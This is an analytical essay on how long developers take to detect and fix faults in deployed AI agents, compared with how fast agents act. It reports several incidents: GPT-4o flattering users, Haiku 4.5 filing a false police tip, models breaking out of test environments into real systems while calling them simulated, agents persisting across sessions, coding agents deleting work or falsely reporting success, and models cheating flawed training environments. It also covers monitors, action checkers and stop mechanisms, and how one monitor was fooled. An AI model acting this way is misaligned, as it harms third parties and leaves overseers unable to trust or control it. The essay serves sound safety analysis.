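In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' reactions and its own monitoring had made the problem clear. Engineers edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

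The correction took about five days, including three to notice the fault. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and none of the pre-release tests specifically measured flattery. OpenAI decided to go ahead, so part of the failure lay in how it weighed the testers' impressions against its quantitative results.

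Anthropic took much longer to discover that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, had sent the police a false tip about a murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved killings. The model sent the tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page did not describe a suspect.

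Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The police site's spam filter caught the tip, so no investigator acted on it.

According to a police statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Anthropic also stopped the automated test and added a check for future tests. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable. Anthropic was still changing its training to make such behaviour less likely when it published its own report on 9 October, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

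The order in which Anthropic searched explains some of the delay. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it began reviewing records of past tests in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests. It looked for serious incidents first and milder ones later. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, but a fault that looks minor can last longer as a result.

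The same model had a very different fault in February 2026, when it began returning errors. *Elevated errors on Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026), an entry on Anthropic's public status page, shows that the company announced an investigation at 14:06 UTC. It had identified the cause by 14:54 and put a fix in place by 14:57, then monitored the results for another hour before closing the case. A server can count failed requests automatically, but a false tip is harder to detect because it registers as a successfully completed form.

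The longest of the four lags involved cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into practice targets. A configuration error had left some of the tests connected to the internet, and in January 2026 an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and reported three such incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), but missed the one from January. Staff found it in August while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator.

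Each run in these incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The intrusion went unnoticed from January to August, a period of at least six months, which is more than 120 times as long as the longest run.

| Case | Start | Detection | Fix | Lag | Longest stage before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | Rollback complete around 29 April | About 5 days | Detection, about 3 days |
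| Haiku 4.5's errors | By 14:06 UTC, 23 February 2026 | By 14:06 | 14:57 | At least 51 minutes | Diagnosis, about 48 minutes |
| Haiku 4.5's false tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | Test stopped after detection; training changes unfinished on 9 October | At least 72 days for the test and 83 for the model | Detection, 72 days |
| Opus 4.6's intrusion | January 2026 | August | Stricter test environments by 9 September | About 6 to 8 months | Detection, at least 6 months |

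The start dates are those of the first known cases, so some of the faults may be older. Sources disagree on the year of another fault, in which Anthropic's models submitted 19 visa applications to a live State Department website during tests. PJ Media dates the applications to August 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them to August 2026. Anthropic told officials in October 2026, either more than 13 months or less than ten weeks later.

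The two slowest corrections concern Anthropic's own tests, where the company had complete records and full power to stop the model. Its staff could have found both faults earlier if they had looked in the right place. OpenAI had an advantage with GPT-4o because many people were reading the model's answers and could recognise flattery. Few people read the full record of what an agent does in an automated test or a customer's back office.

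Stopping a harmful activity can also be much quicker than correcting the model. Anthropic could isolate its tests from the internet without understanding why the models had behaved as they did. In one of the other incidents, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real systems it attacked as simulated, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause for this behaviour. When Anthropic recreated part of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Months after the incident, the fault was only partly fixed.

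### From detection to repair

Once someone has noticed a fault, the time it takes to fix depends heavily on its cause. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed several thousand incidents in the systems that Meta uses to rank and recommend content. The median time to bring an incident under control varied more than tenfold across causes. Engineers could end some incidents by reversing a recent change or sending traffic elsewhere. Others required them to repair data or retrain a model, and then check the result across several services.

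Ghosh and colleagues give only relative times, so the slowest kinds of incident may have taken hours or weeks. Their figures include diagnosis and coordination as well as repair.

Diagnosis is difficult because one symptom can have many causes. In one group of incidents, Meta's systems suddenly rejected requests and programs kept shutting down. The cause could be a fault in another service, a test that generated extra traffic, a software change, or requests in an incompatible format. Reversing a recent change can help engineers test a diagnosis. If the service does not recover, the change was probably not the only cause. OpenAI could roll GPT-4o back quickly because its flattery had begun with a known update. If a fault has built up over several updates, or comes from a change in how people use the system, there may be no good version to return to.

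Meta now uses AI agents to help with diagnosis. The agents typically produce a first useful hypothesis in seven minutes and a final conclusion in about 15. They identify the exact cause in 45% of the cases that Meta has scored and give at least a useful lead in 60%. Engineers still decide what to do, and a plausible wrong answer can delay them. When engineers had this help, incidents took about 52% less time to go from detection to mitigation. That figure comes from comparing groups of incidents, not from a controlled experiment, so differences between the groups may explain some of the reduction.

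Even cutting the time after detection by 52% does little to shorten the total correction time when a fault takes months to notice. For the insurer in the earlier example, it would save three to seven days out of 66 to 73.

### Agents that repair their own programs

An AI system that noticed and repaired its own faults could avoid much of this delay. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested how well current agents do this. The agents wrote programs for tasks such as playing an arcade game or adding and removing servers as demand changed. The programs could run without consulting an AI model at every step, and the agents improved them over several rounds by studying what went wrong. In some versions of the experiment, the agents also had to write checks that would raise an alarm if a program's assumptions stopped being true.

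The researchers then let each program run on its own and changed something in its environment, after confirming that the task would still be possible. They counted a program as failing if its performance fell below half its original level. Finally, they called the agent back to repair every failure, whether or not the checks had raised an alarm, without telling it what had changed.

In four of the five types of task, the checks missed at least half of the failures. For the main agent, OpenAI's Codex, they missed 52% in the game Seaquest, 55% in the game Kangaroo, 64% in server management and 89% in AppWorld, where the program compiles a daily report from several apps. They caught every failure in Craftax, a survival game, but there were only eight. Codex could repair most of the unreported failures, including 69 of 77 in Seaquest and all 92 in server management and AppWorld.

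A check can miss a complete failure, as one did in the game Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine that rescues divers. One program checked that the number of divers on board always rose by one when the submarine reached a diver. The researchers then made the divers swim away from the submarine. The submarine never reached another diver, so the number of rescues fell to zero, but the check had nothing to test and raised no alarm.

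A much simpler rule, which raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number, missed only 7% of the failures in Seaquest. The rule was no use in AppWorld because the program there had no way to check whether its report was correct.

To measure the effect of delay, Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before the fourth day. If nobody called the agent, the Seaquest program achieved 35% of what it would have without the change. Calling the agent on the day of the change raised this to 86%. The difference is about five days' work over the seven affected days, so each day of delay lost roughly 0.7 of a normal day's output. The daily loss was about the same in server management and slightly higher, about 0.8, in AppWorld.

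This loss grows at a steady rate because the failing programs mostly just stopped doing useful work. The experiment does not show how much harm delay would cause if a program spread its errors to other systems.

If the program's own checks decided when to call for help, replacing Codex with a perfect repairer would have raised the ten-day result by only one percentage point in Seaquest and three in server management. Keeping Codex but replacing the checks with a general monitor, which the researchers built from records of normal runs, raised it by 35 and 28 points. Repair was the main obstacle for two weaker models. Their repairs usually failed, so the monitor raised their results only from 38% to 46% and 47%.

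The general monitor also reacted to many harmless changes. In server management, it called the agent in 83% of the deployments in which something had changed, compared with 42% for the program's own checks. The general monitor was still the better choice unless each call used up more than 3.7 days' work.

These results partly support the view that regular revision works. Over three generations of the server-management programs, the share of failures that the checks missed fell from 95% to 79% and then to 64%. But the agents kept a new version only if it did the task better, so nothing in the process rewarded reliable checks. A single paragraph of instructions had a much larger effect on Codex. When Codex learned that it would be called back only if a check broke, its new programs missed 6% of the failures in Seaquest instead of 69%, and none in AppWorld instead of 95%. Three open-weight models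 given the same explanation still missed between 84% and 100%.

The exact percentages are uncertain because five of the changes caused 187 of the 295 failures in Seaquest, and some tasks involved only a few programs with checks. Once Cao and colleagues allow for this, AppWorld is the only case where they can be confident that the checks miss more than half of all failures.

### What a fix does not reach

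The release date of a fix can understate the correction lag, because some copies of the system may never receive the fix. Companies often keep older models available after releasing better ones, and the improvements don't protect people who are still running the older models. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 and was still using it in its own tests nine months later, after it had released several newer models.

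Customers may also resist a replacement. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, but users complained, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. If OpenAI had been relying on GPT-5 to correct a fault in GPT-4o, paying customers could have kept using the faulty model for another six months.

Downloaded models, such as five of the seven in Cao and colleagues' study, are even harder to correct because people can keep using an old version and may not hear that the developer has published a better one.

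A change of wording may not work equally well on every model. The paragraph that nearly eliminated Codex's missed failures did little for the open models. A business that runs agents on models from several developers would therefore have to test a new instruction on each model before considering the fault fixed.

Replacing a model also does not change the programs it has already written. In the same study, those programs ran without the model. If an agent had written a faulty program for managing servers, its developer could release a much better model the next day and the program would keep making the same mistakes. Someone would have to find every such program and call the new model to revise it.

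Agents that are already running can miss an update too. If an agent loads its instructions at the start of a 34-hour run, a change the developer makes two hours in has no effect on the remaining 32. The developer has to stop the run or find a way to change the agent's instructions while it is working. Stopping a single session may not be enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes an agent, running on OpenAI models, that used file-sharing services to carry its progress from one temporary session to the next.

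People may also have to clean up what a system has already done. When Anthropic stopped the test that had produced the false tip, the tip was still in the police site's records. The police learned of it nine days later and could then confirm that nobody had acted on it. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives might have spent those nine days on a false lead, even though the test had stopped.

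### Faults that nobody has found

Published cases include only faults that somebody noticed. The people affected often cannot detect the harm, even when it happens on their own computers. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its July disclosure, and that neither had detected the intrusion. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip either. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, did detect the agent running on OpenAI models inside its systems in July 2026, partly with its own AI-based defences.

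Anthropic's two searches give some idea of how much a developer can miss. The first found three of the four intrusions that Anthropic now knows about. The second covered about 481 million records, of which an automatic scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. That review found all four and no other serious incidents, which is good evidence that few similar intrusions remain in those records. But both searches relied on AI to recognise an incident, so both could miss the same kinds of incident. When Anthropic tested one type of monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the target was only a simulation and missed the incident.

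People are less likely to have searched for milder faults. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases with little real-world impact, which the company found only after broadening its review. Many companies that use AI agents would have no reason to search so widely for faults that no one had complained about.

Quick corrections can also go unrecorded. Engineers fix many small faults before anyone outside the company hears of them, and a developer has little reason to report a bad prompt that lasted ten minutes. The published cases therefore can't establish how long a typical correction takes, but they show that lags of several months occur, even at a company that keeps and reviews detailed records.

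Recent cases tend to make the lag look too short, because the faults that take longest to find have not been found yet. Suppose faults begin at a steady rate throughout a year, and developers take 10 days to find each fault in half of the cases and 300 days in the other half. By the end of the year, they will have found 97% of the first group but only 18% of the second. The known faults will have taken about 55 days to find on average, while the average for all faults is 155 days.

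## How fast deployed agents act and whether the harm compounds

Whether a lag of five days or five months is too long depends on what the system does in the meantime. AI companies can measure part of this directly, because they log how long their agents run and how often people step in.

### How long agents work unattended

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. It timed each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turn in every thousand lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months before, although later that month it fell somewhat.

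In a typical turn, a user who is watching can respond to a mistake within about a minute. Long turns are rare, but they give an agent much more time to make mistakes before anyone looks.

The length of a turn is an imperfect measure of how much an agent does, because Claude can split a task among subagents that work at the same time, and the same model can run at different speeds. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as fast. If an agent spent all its time producing output, a customer who switched this mode on would cut the time it took to do a given amount of damage by 60% without changing its objective.

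People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of how often people catch harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive.

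The researchers also examined 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 80% of the calls came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. The measured share fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

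Only 0.8% of the actions, or one in 125, appeared irreversible. Many of these would be harmless, since the category includes sending an email to a customer. But an agent that worked 50 times as fast would also take irreversible actions 50 times as often.

People are also handing more work to agents. A later analysis by Anthropic found that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile, daily use more than doubled in a month, to $23,000. Some of the increase may reflect more expensive models or longer tasks rather than more agents. Either way, the researchers had no extra time to check the results.

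### What a 27-hour task measures

The best-known measure of agents' progress, the time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is also in hours, but those hours are how long a task takes a human expert, not how long it takes the agent. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours is likely to succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert five hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons measure task length by how long a human expert takes, so an agent with a 27-hour horizon could finish a 27-hour task in three hours, nine times as fast as the expert, or take the full 27 hours.

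The time horizon also does not measure how long people can safely leave an agent alone. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that the test tasks are relatively tidy and that many jobs require far better than 50% reliability. The time people need for some tasks is also uncertain. In the version of the test that METR (2026) released in January, researchers measured human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

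If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(2/3.6), or about 1.5, in two months, so a 27-hour horizon would become about 40 hours. In six months, it would become about 3.2 times as long.

This growth comes from new models, so an agent that keeps the same model does not gain a longer horizon while its developer looks for a fault. But if the developer corrects the fault by moving to a newer model, the new agent may be able to take on tasks 50% longer. Unless people divide up its work, it will then take more steps between reviews than the agent whose faults the developer had studied. OpenAI had this problem with its long-running model, which misbehaved in ways that tests designed for earlier models had missed.

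Horizons on real work seem to be much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tests were 33 to 41 times longer. But agents are improving at real work too. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed rose from 23% to 46%, among tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

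If Naam is right, people may have less reason to give agents long tasks. If they still do, a lower success rate offers no protection, because an agent can take hundreds of actions before it fails.

Models also appear weaker at judgement than at coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If they have similar trouble recognising subtle misbehaviour, agents may become able to do longer tasks before other agents can check that work.

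### What goes wrong in coding sessions

The best evidence on everyday harm comes from software developers. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public software projects between September 2024 and April 2026. They counted an episode as misalignment only if the developer objected to or corrected what the agent had done. A language model picked out 29,896 possible episodes, then rejected almost half in a second pass because the conversation did not support them, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

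Most episodes did little damage:

| Result of the episode | Share |
|---|---|
| Cost the developer only effort or trust | 90.50% |
| Damaged something that was easy to restore | 8.44% |
| Damaged something that was hard to restore | 0.07% |
| No damage, or impossible to tell | 0.99% |

About three-quarters of the damage affected only the code or the task at hand, such as a program that no longer ran. The 0.07% amounts to 11 episodes, nine of which affected the wider project or something outside it. In one of the 11, an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it. In another, an agent finalised a software release without asking for confirmation.

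These figures support the claim that faults usually appear in small, recoverable forms, but they also show that recovery depends heavily on someone paying attention. Among the 1,504 episodes that the agent or developer visibly resolved, the agent corrected itself after the developer objected in 91% and without prompting in only 3%. Tang and colleagues doubt that developers can keep paying this much attention as agents do more work in the background.

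They found some sign of the problem in command-line sessions, where developers tend to hand over broader tasks. Misalignment was less frequent there, at 0.05 episodes per user message compared with 0.13 in code editors. But when damage occurred, it was outside the project in 7.8% of cases, compared with 1.6% in editors.

A developer who corrects an agent during a session usually fixes only the task, not the agent. Another developer may meet the same fault a minute later, and it will persist until the company behind the agent finds and removes it. Some of this slower correction seems to be happening. The rate of misalignment fell by about eight episodes per thousand user messages each month, though partly because people were using agents differently. Inaccurate reports and breaches of explicit instructions made up a growing share of the remaining episodes. An agent that wrongly reports success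 is especially hard to correct, because the developer has less reason to look for a fault.

Even 20,574 sessions are too few to rule out rare harm. If a kind of harm never occurred in that many independent sessions, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 6,900, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent used for a million sessions a day would cause the harm about 146 times a day. The uncertainty is greater here because many of the sessions came from the same projects and so were not independent.

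The count of 11 severe episodes is uncertain. The language model's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of a test sample, and the experts agreed with each other in 71%. If one in a thousand of the episodes rated as causing only wasted effort had done lasting damage, the number of severe episodes would rise from 11 to about 26. The method also misses any harm the developer never noticed, such as a password the agent exposed.

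### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Coding agents still act slowly compared with other software. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier study of 6,000 command-line sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session. In 2012, a trading program at the American broker Knight Capital mistakenly made about 1,500 trades a second. The incident is one of the clearest documented cases of software doing damage faster than its operators could stop it, though the program was not AI in the modern sense.

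The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that switched this function on. The function had originally stopped trading once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and never retested the rest.

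When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept trading to fill orders it had already filled. Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion short. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million per minute of trading.

Starting at 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Once trading began, senior staff quickly saw a large position building up but could not tell where it was coming from.

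They tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, but this made things worse by activating the old function on those servers too. A rollback like this ended GPT-4o's flattery, but this one failed because the fault was in the older version.

The harm accumulated but did not compound, since the faulty trades did not cause further faulty trades. The rate of harm probably rose when the attempted fix spread the fault to more servers. Like Wiener's bottle factory, Knight suffered ruinous losses because a process kept running, but it had minutes rather than months to react. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were building up but had not connected the limit to anything that would stop trading. At the average pace, the positions would have passed the limit in about a second. In the SEC's view, the speed of automated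 trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

The case also counts against the hope that small failures prepare people for large ones. In October 2011, ten months before the larger failure, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight had plenty of time to make a correction, but it only changed the system responsible and added an item to a checklist. It did not examine more broadly whether its other systems could send bad orders.

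### From one system to the next

AI agents have also done harm outside the systems where their developers meant them to work. In July 2026, during security tests, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to find out what the models could do. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the break-in as an unintended result of the models trying to solve the tests.

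The agents had been using Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, to communicate with one another since May. In early July they compromised it and caused an outage. They then used a previously unknown flaw in the same program to reach the internet and attack Hugging Face. They also used login details that other organisations had left publicly exposed.

Speed alone does not explain why nobody prevented the attack. The agents may have worked faster than people could follow once they were out, but OpenAI's engineers had seen the unauthorised traffic about two months earlier. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

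This is also the AI case in which harm comes closest to compounding. An agent that breaks into one system may find the means to enter several more, and if it does the same from each of those, the number of compromised systems can grow exponentially. Some computer worms spread this way. The events OpenAI describes look more like a chain, in which each break-in led to the next, and they do not show that the number of compromised systems kept doubling.

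### Whether the harm compounds

None of the AI incidents described so far clearly shows compounding harm. GPT-4o's flattery reached many people, but one flattering answer did not lead to more. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was a single act. Anthropic's models broke into real systems at least four times, but Anthropic has not reported that one intrusion led to the others.

Misalignment can cluster in consecutive sessions without compounding. Tang and colleagues found that if one session in a project contained misalignment, the next did so 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. Faults may carry over, perhaps because an agent builds on its own earlier mistakes, or some projects may be harder than others. But if those two percentages stay constant, the share of sessions with misalignment settles at 0.336/(1 − 0.519 + 0.336), or about 41%, however high it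 was to begin with, whereas a compounding harm would keep rising.

Harm can also grow exponentially because people are using more AI. Suppose an agent makes the same mistake in one task out of every thousand, and the number of tasks rises by 62% a month, as the median OpenAI researcher's spending did in October. After 72 days, which is how long Anthropic took to discover the false tip, the agent would be making about three times as many mistakes a day. These mistakes would not cause further mistakes, though, so developers would not have to fix them faster than they spread, and a fix that removed half of them would halve the harm. Each day of delay would still add more mistakes than the day before.

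The lack of a clear case is weak evidence that compounding will remain rare. Until recently, most agents worked on separate tasks for separate people, which gave errors few ways to spread. Errors can spread in more ways among agents that share databases, write code for one another or exchange messages. A developer might also mistake the effects of a compounding fault for unrelated incidents.

### Correction lag compared with the speed of harm

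The known cases differ greatly in how long the harm took and how long people took to respond.

| Case | How fast the harm developed | Time until people stopped or fixed it | Shape of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | About $10 million a minute | About 45 minutes | Steady, with losses nobody could recover |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Reached users within about a day, then continued | About 5 days | Steady |
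| Haiku 4.5's false tip, 2026 | One form | 72 days to discover it and stop the test | Bounded, because a filter caught it |
| Opus 4.6's intrusion, 2026 | At most about a day and a half | At least 6 months | Irreversible, since nobody can undo the access |
| A coding agent's deletion of unsaved work | One action | Too late without another copy | Irreversible |

Faster revision would have reduced the harm from GPT-4o's flattery. If OpenAI had restored the old version after three days instead of five, people would have received about 40% fewer flattering answers. At Knight, a faster response would have saved a great deal of money, but only if it came within minutes, which no schedule of regular updates could have allowed.

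In the last three cases, the damage was complete long before anyone corrected the fault, so a faster correction could only have prevented repetitions. Preventing repetitions can matter a great deal. By the time Anthropic found the January intrusion, its models had also broken into real systems in three other incidents. But the false tip did no harm because a spam filter was already in place.

A developer could hold a compounding harm steady only if its correction lag is shorter than 1.44 times the harm's doubling time with simple correction, or 2.9 times with more sophisticated correction.

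| Correction lag | Shortest manageable doubling time, simple correction | Shortest manageable doubling time, sophisticated correction | Growth during the lag if the harm doubles weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 3.5 days | 1.7 days | 1.6 times |
| 72 days | 50 days | 25 days | About 1,250 times |
| 180 days | 125 days | 62 days | About 55 million times |

A developer who took five days could contain a harm that doubled weekly. One who took 72 days would have to rely instead on shutting the system down or on the harm running out of things to affect. The harm in the last row would not actually grow 55 million times, but the figure gives an idea of how much too long a six-month lag is.

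This comparison may be too pessimistic about long lags, because a compounding harm becomes easier to notice as it grows. The false tip stayed hidden for 72 days partly because there was only one. Suppose a fault starts with a single bad record, the number doubles every week, and staff notice when it reaches 100, after about 47 days. If they then took two days to put a fix in place, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the number would reach only about 122.

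Noticing the harm at the same size helps much less when it grows quickly. If the number of records doubled every day, staff would notice within a week, but the number would grow from 100 to 400 during the two days they spent on the fix. If it doubled every hour, it would pass a million about 13 hours after staff noticed.

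## Whether correction can be made faster or action slower

Defenders of revision can treat the speed of correction and the speed of an agent's actions as engineering choices, because developers can change both. Developers can hand part of the correction to software that works as fast as the agent, and they can limit what the agent does before a person has checked. But Aguirre expects competition to push developers towards giving up control, which would leave both speeds unchanged.

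### Checks before each action

An automatic check can stop a harmful action before it happens. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents one for agents that operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. A second language model checks each action before the computer carries it out. It flags actions that follow someone else's instructions, such as commands an attacker has hidden in a web page, and actions that would do unauthorised harm or have nothing to do with the user's task. It does not flag actions that are merely inefficient. The checker approves obvious steps after a quick look and examines the rest more closely. When it flags an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can propose up to three alternatives.

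In live tests with three agents, checking took 7.2 seconds of an average 28.1-second step, making steps about a third longer. The checker flagged 16% of steps, and the agents replaced 78% of the flagged actions with ones the checker accepted. For an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 60% to 6%. Its success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 42.9% to 40.7%, while the other two agents did slightly better than before.

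The checker was worse at recognising bad actions that no attacker had prompted, which are the ones a flawed objective would produce. It also raised false alarms. On 2,264 human-labelled steps, the most accurate version caught 77% of the off-task actions and wrongly flagged about 7% of the acceptable ones. Nearly half of those steps were off-task, probably far more than in normal use. If only one step in 100 were off-task and the error rates stayed the same, 10,000 steps would produce 77 correct alarms and about 680 false ones. That many false alarms may be tolerable if the agent only has to propose another action, but not if a person has to review every alarm.

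Stopping an action also leaves the model and its objective unchanged, so the agent may propose the same kind of action in its next session. In the heroin story, each blocked plan led to the most similar plan that avoided the penalty, and an agent could go through such a sequence at machine speed. The checker does give developers time, because it can prevent harm from the faults it recognises while they look for the cause.

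### Stopping a whole run

AI companies built similar checks after the security incidents of summer 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a program that monitors models during tests for attempts to escape the test environment. The program blocks any such attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI gives people a larger role. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of discovering a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security breach, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

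Under this rule, uncertainty leads to a pause, whereas at Knight Capital trading continued while staff looked for the cause. But Knight lost its $460 million in 45 minutes, less than the hour OpenAI allows, and an agent that takes a step every 28 seconds would take about 128 steps in that hour.

OpenAI's pause, which Fortune (2026) described as automatic, did not work automatically in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a badly configured network setting. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run did not stop as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, as NDTV's *OpenAI Builds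 A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports, so stopping the run took much longer than detecting the fault.

OpenAI has since built a central system called Control Room, which stops a job's output within 35 seconds of receiving an order. This makes carrying out a decision much faster, but doesn't reduce the time needed to reach one.

OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face break-in with its new monitoring. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have given staff ample time to act. But OpenAI already knew what this attack looked like, so the replay is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would handle unfamiliar attacks. The same applies to Anthropic's test of its new blocking tools, which stopped every unintended action that the company had reported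 in October.

### A fast loop inside a slow one

Such systems divide correction between two loops. In the fast loop, software compares each action with a standard and blocks the ones that fail. In the slow loop, people study the results and revise the standard. People then have to keep up only with changes in what the standard should cover, rather than with every action.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) justifies this arrangement with the law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. Under this law, a regulator can keep something within bounds only if its responses are as varied as the disturbances it faces. The paper argues that unaided people cannot meet this condition for large numbers of agents. In its version for AI, the variety that people can handle, multiplied by the help from their tools, must at least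 equal the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. As a rough illustration, if staff can judge 200 unusual cases a day and the agents produce 10,000, the tools must sort the cases so that each human judgement settles 50.

Few companies seem close to this. Telukunta and colleagues scored 35 deployments from public information and put all of them in the lowest band of their maturity scale. The result may be too harsh, because the scale gives most weight to a company's weakest area and companies may not publish everything they do.

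If the standard is wrong, the fast loop will apply the mistake quickly and consistently. The checker that Ning and colleagues built sometimes judged relevance to a task too narrowly and flagged legitimate steps. A standard can also leave something out. For example, a check that looked only for logins, purchases and personal data could have approved Haiku 4.5's false police tip in seconds. The correction lag for a gap like this is still the time people take to notice it and revise the standard.

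The people who oversee the fast loop can also fall behind, as happened at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. The company trains its models partly in reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. A model may learn to cheat if cheating can earn it a high score. Automated monitors flagged environments that seemed to have this flaw, and people reviewed the flagged ones. But Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training.

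In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month, which let its slower review process catch up. It rebuilt that process, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and allowed the flagged ones back only after someone had fixed them.

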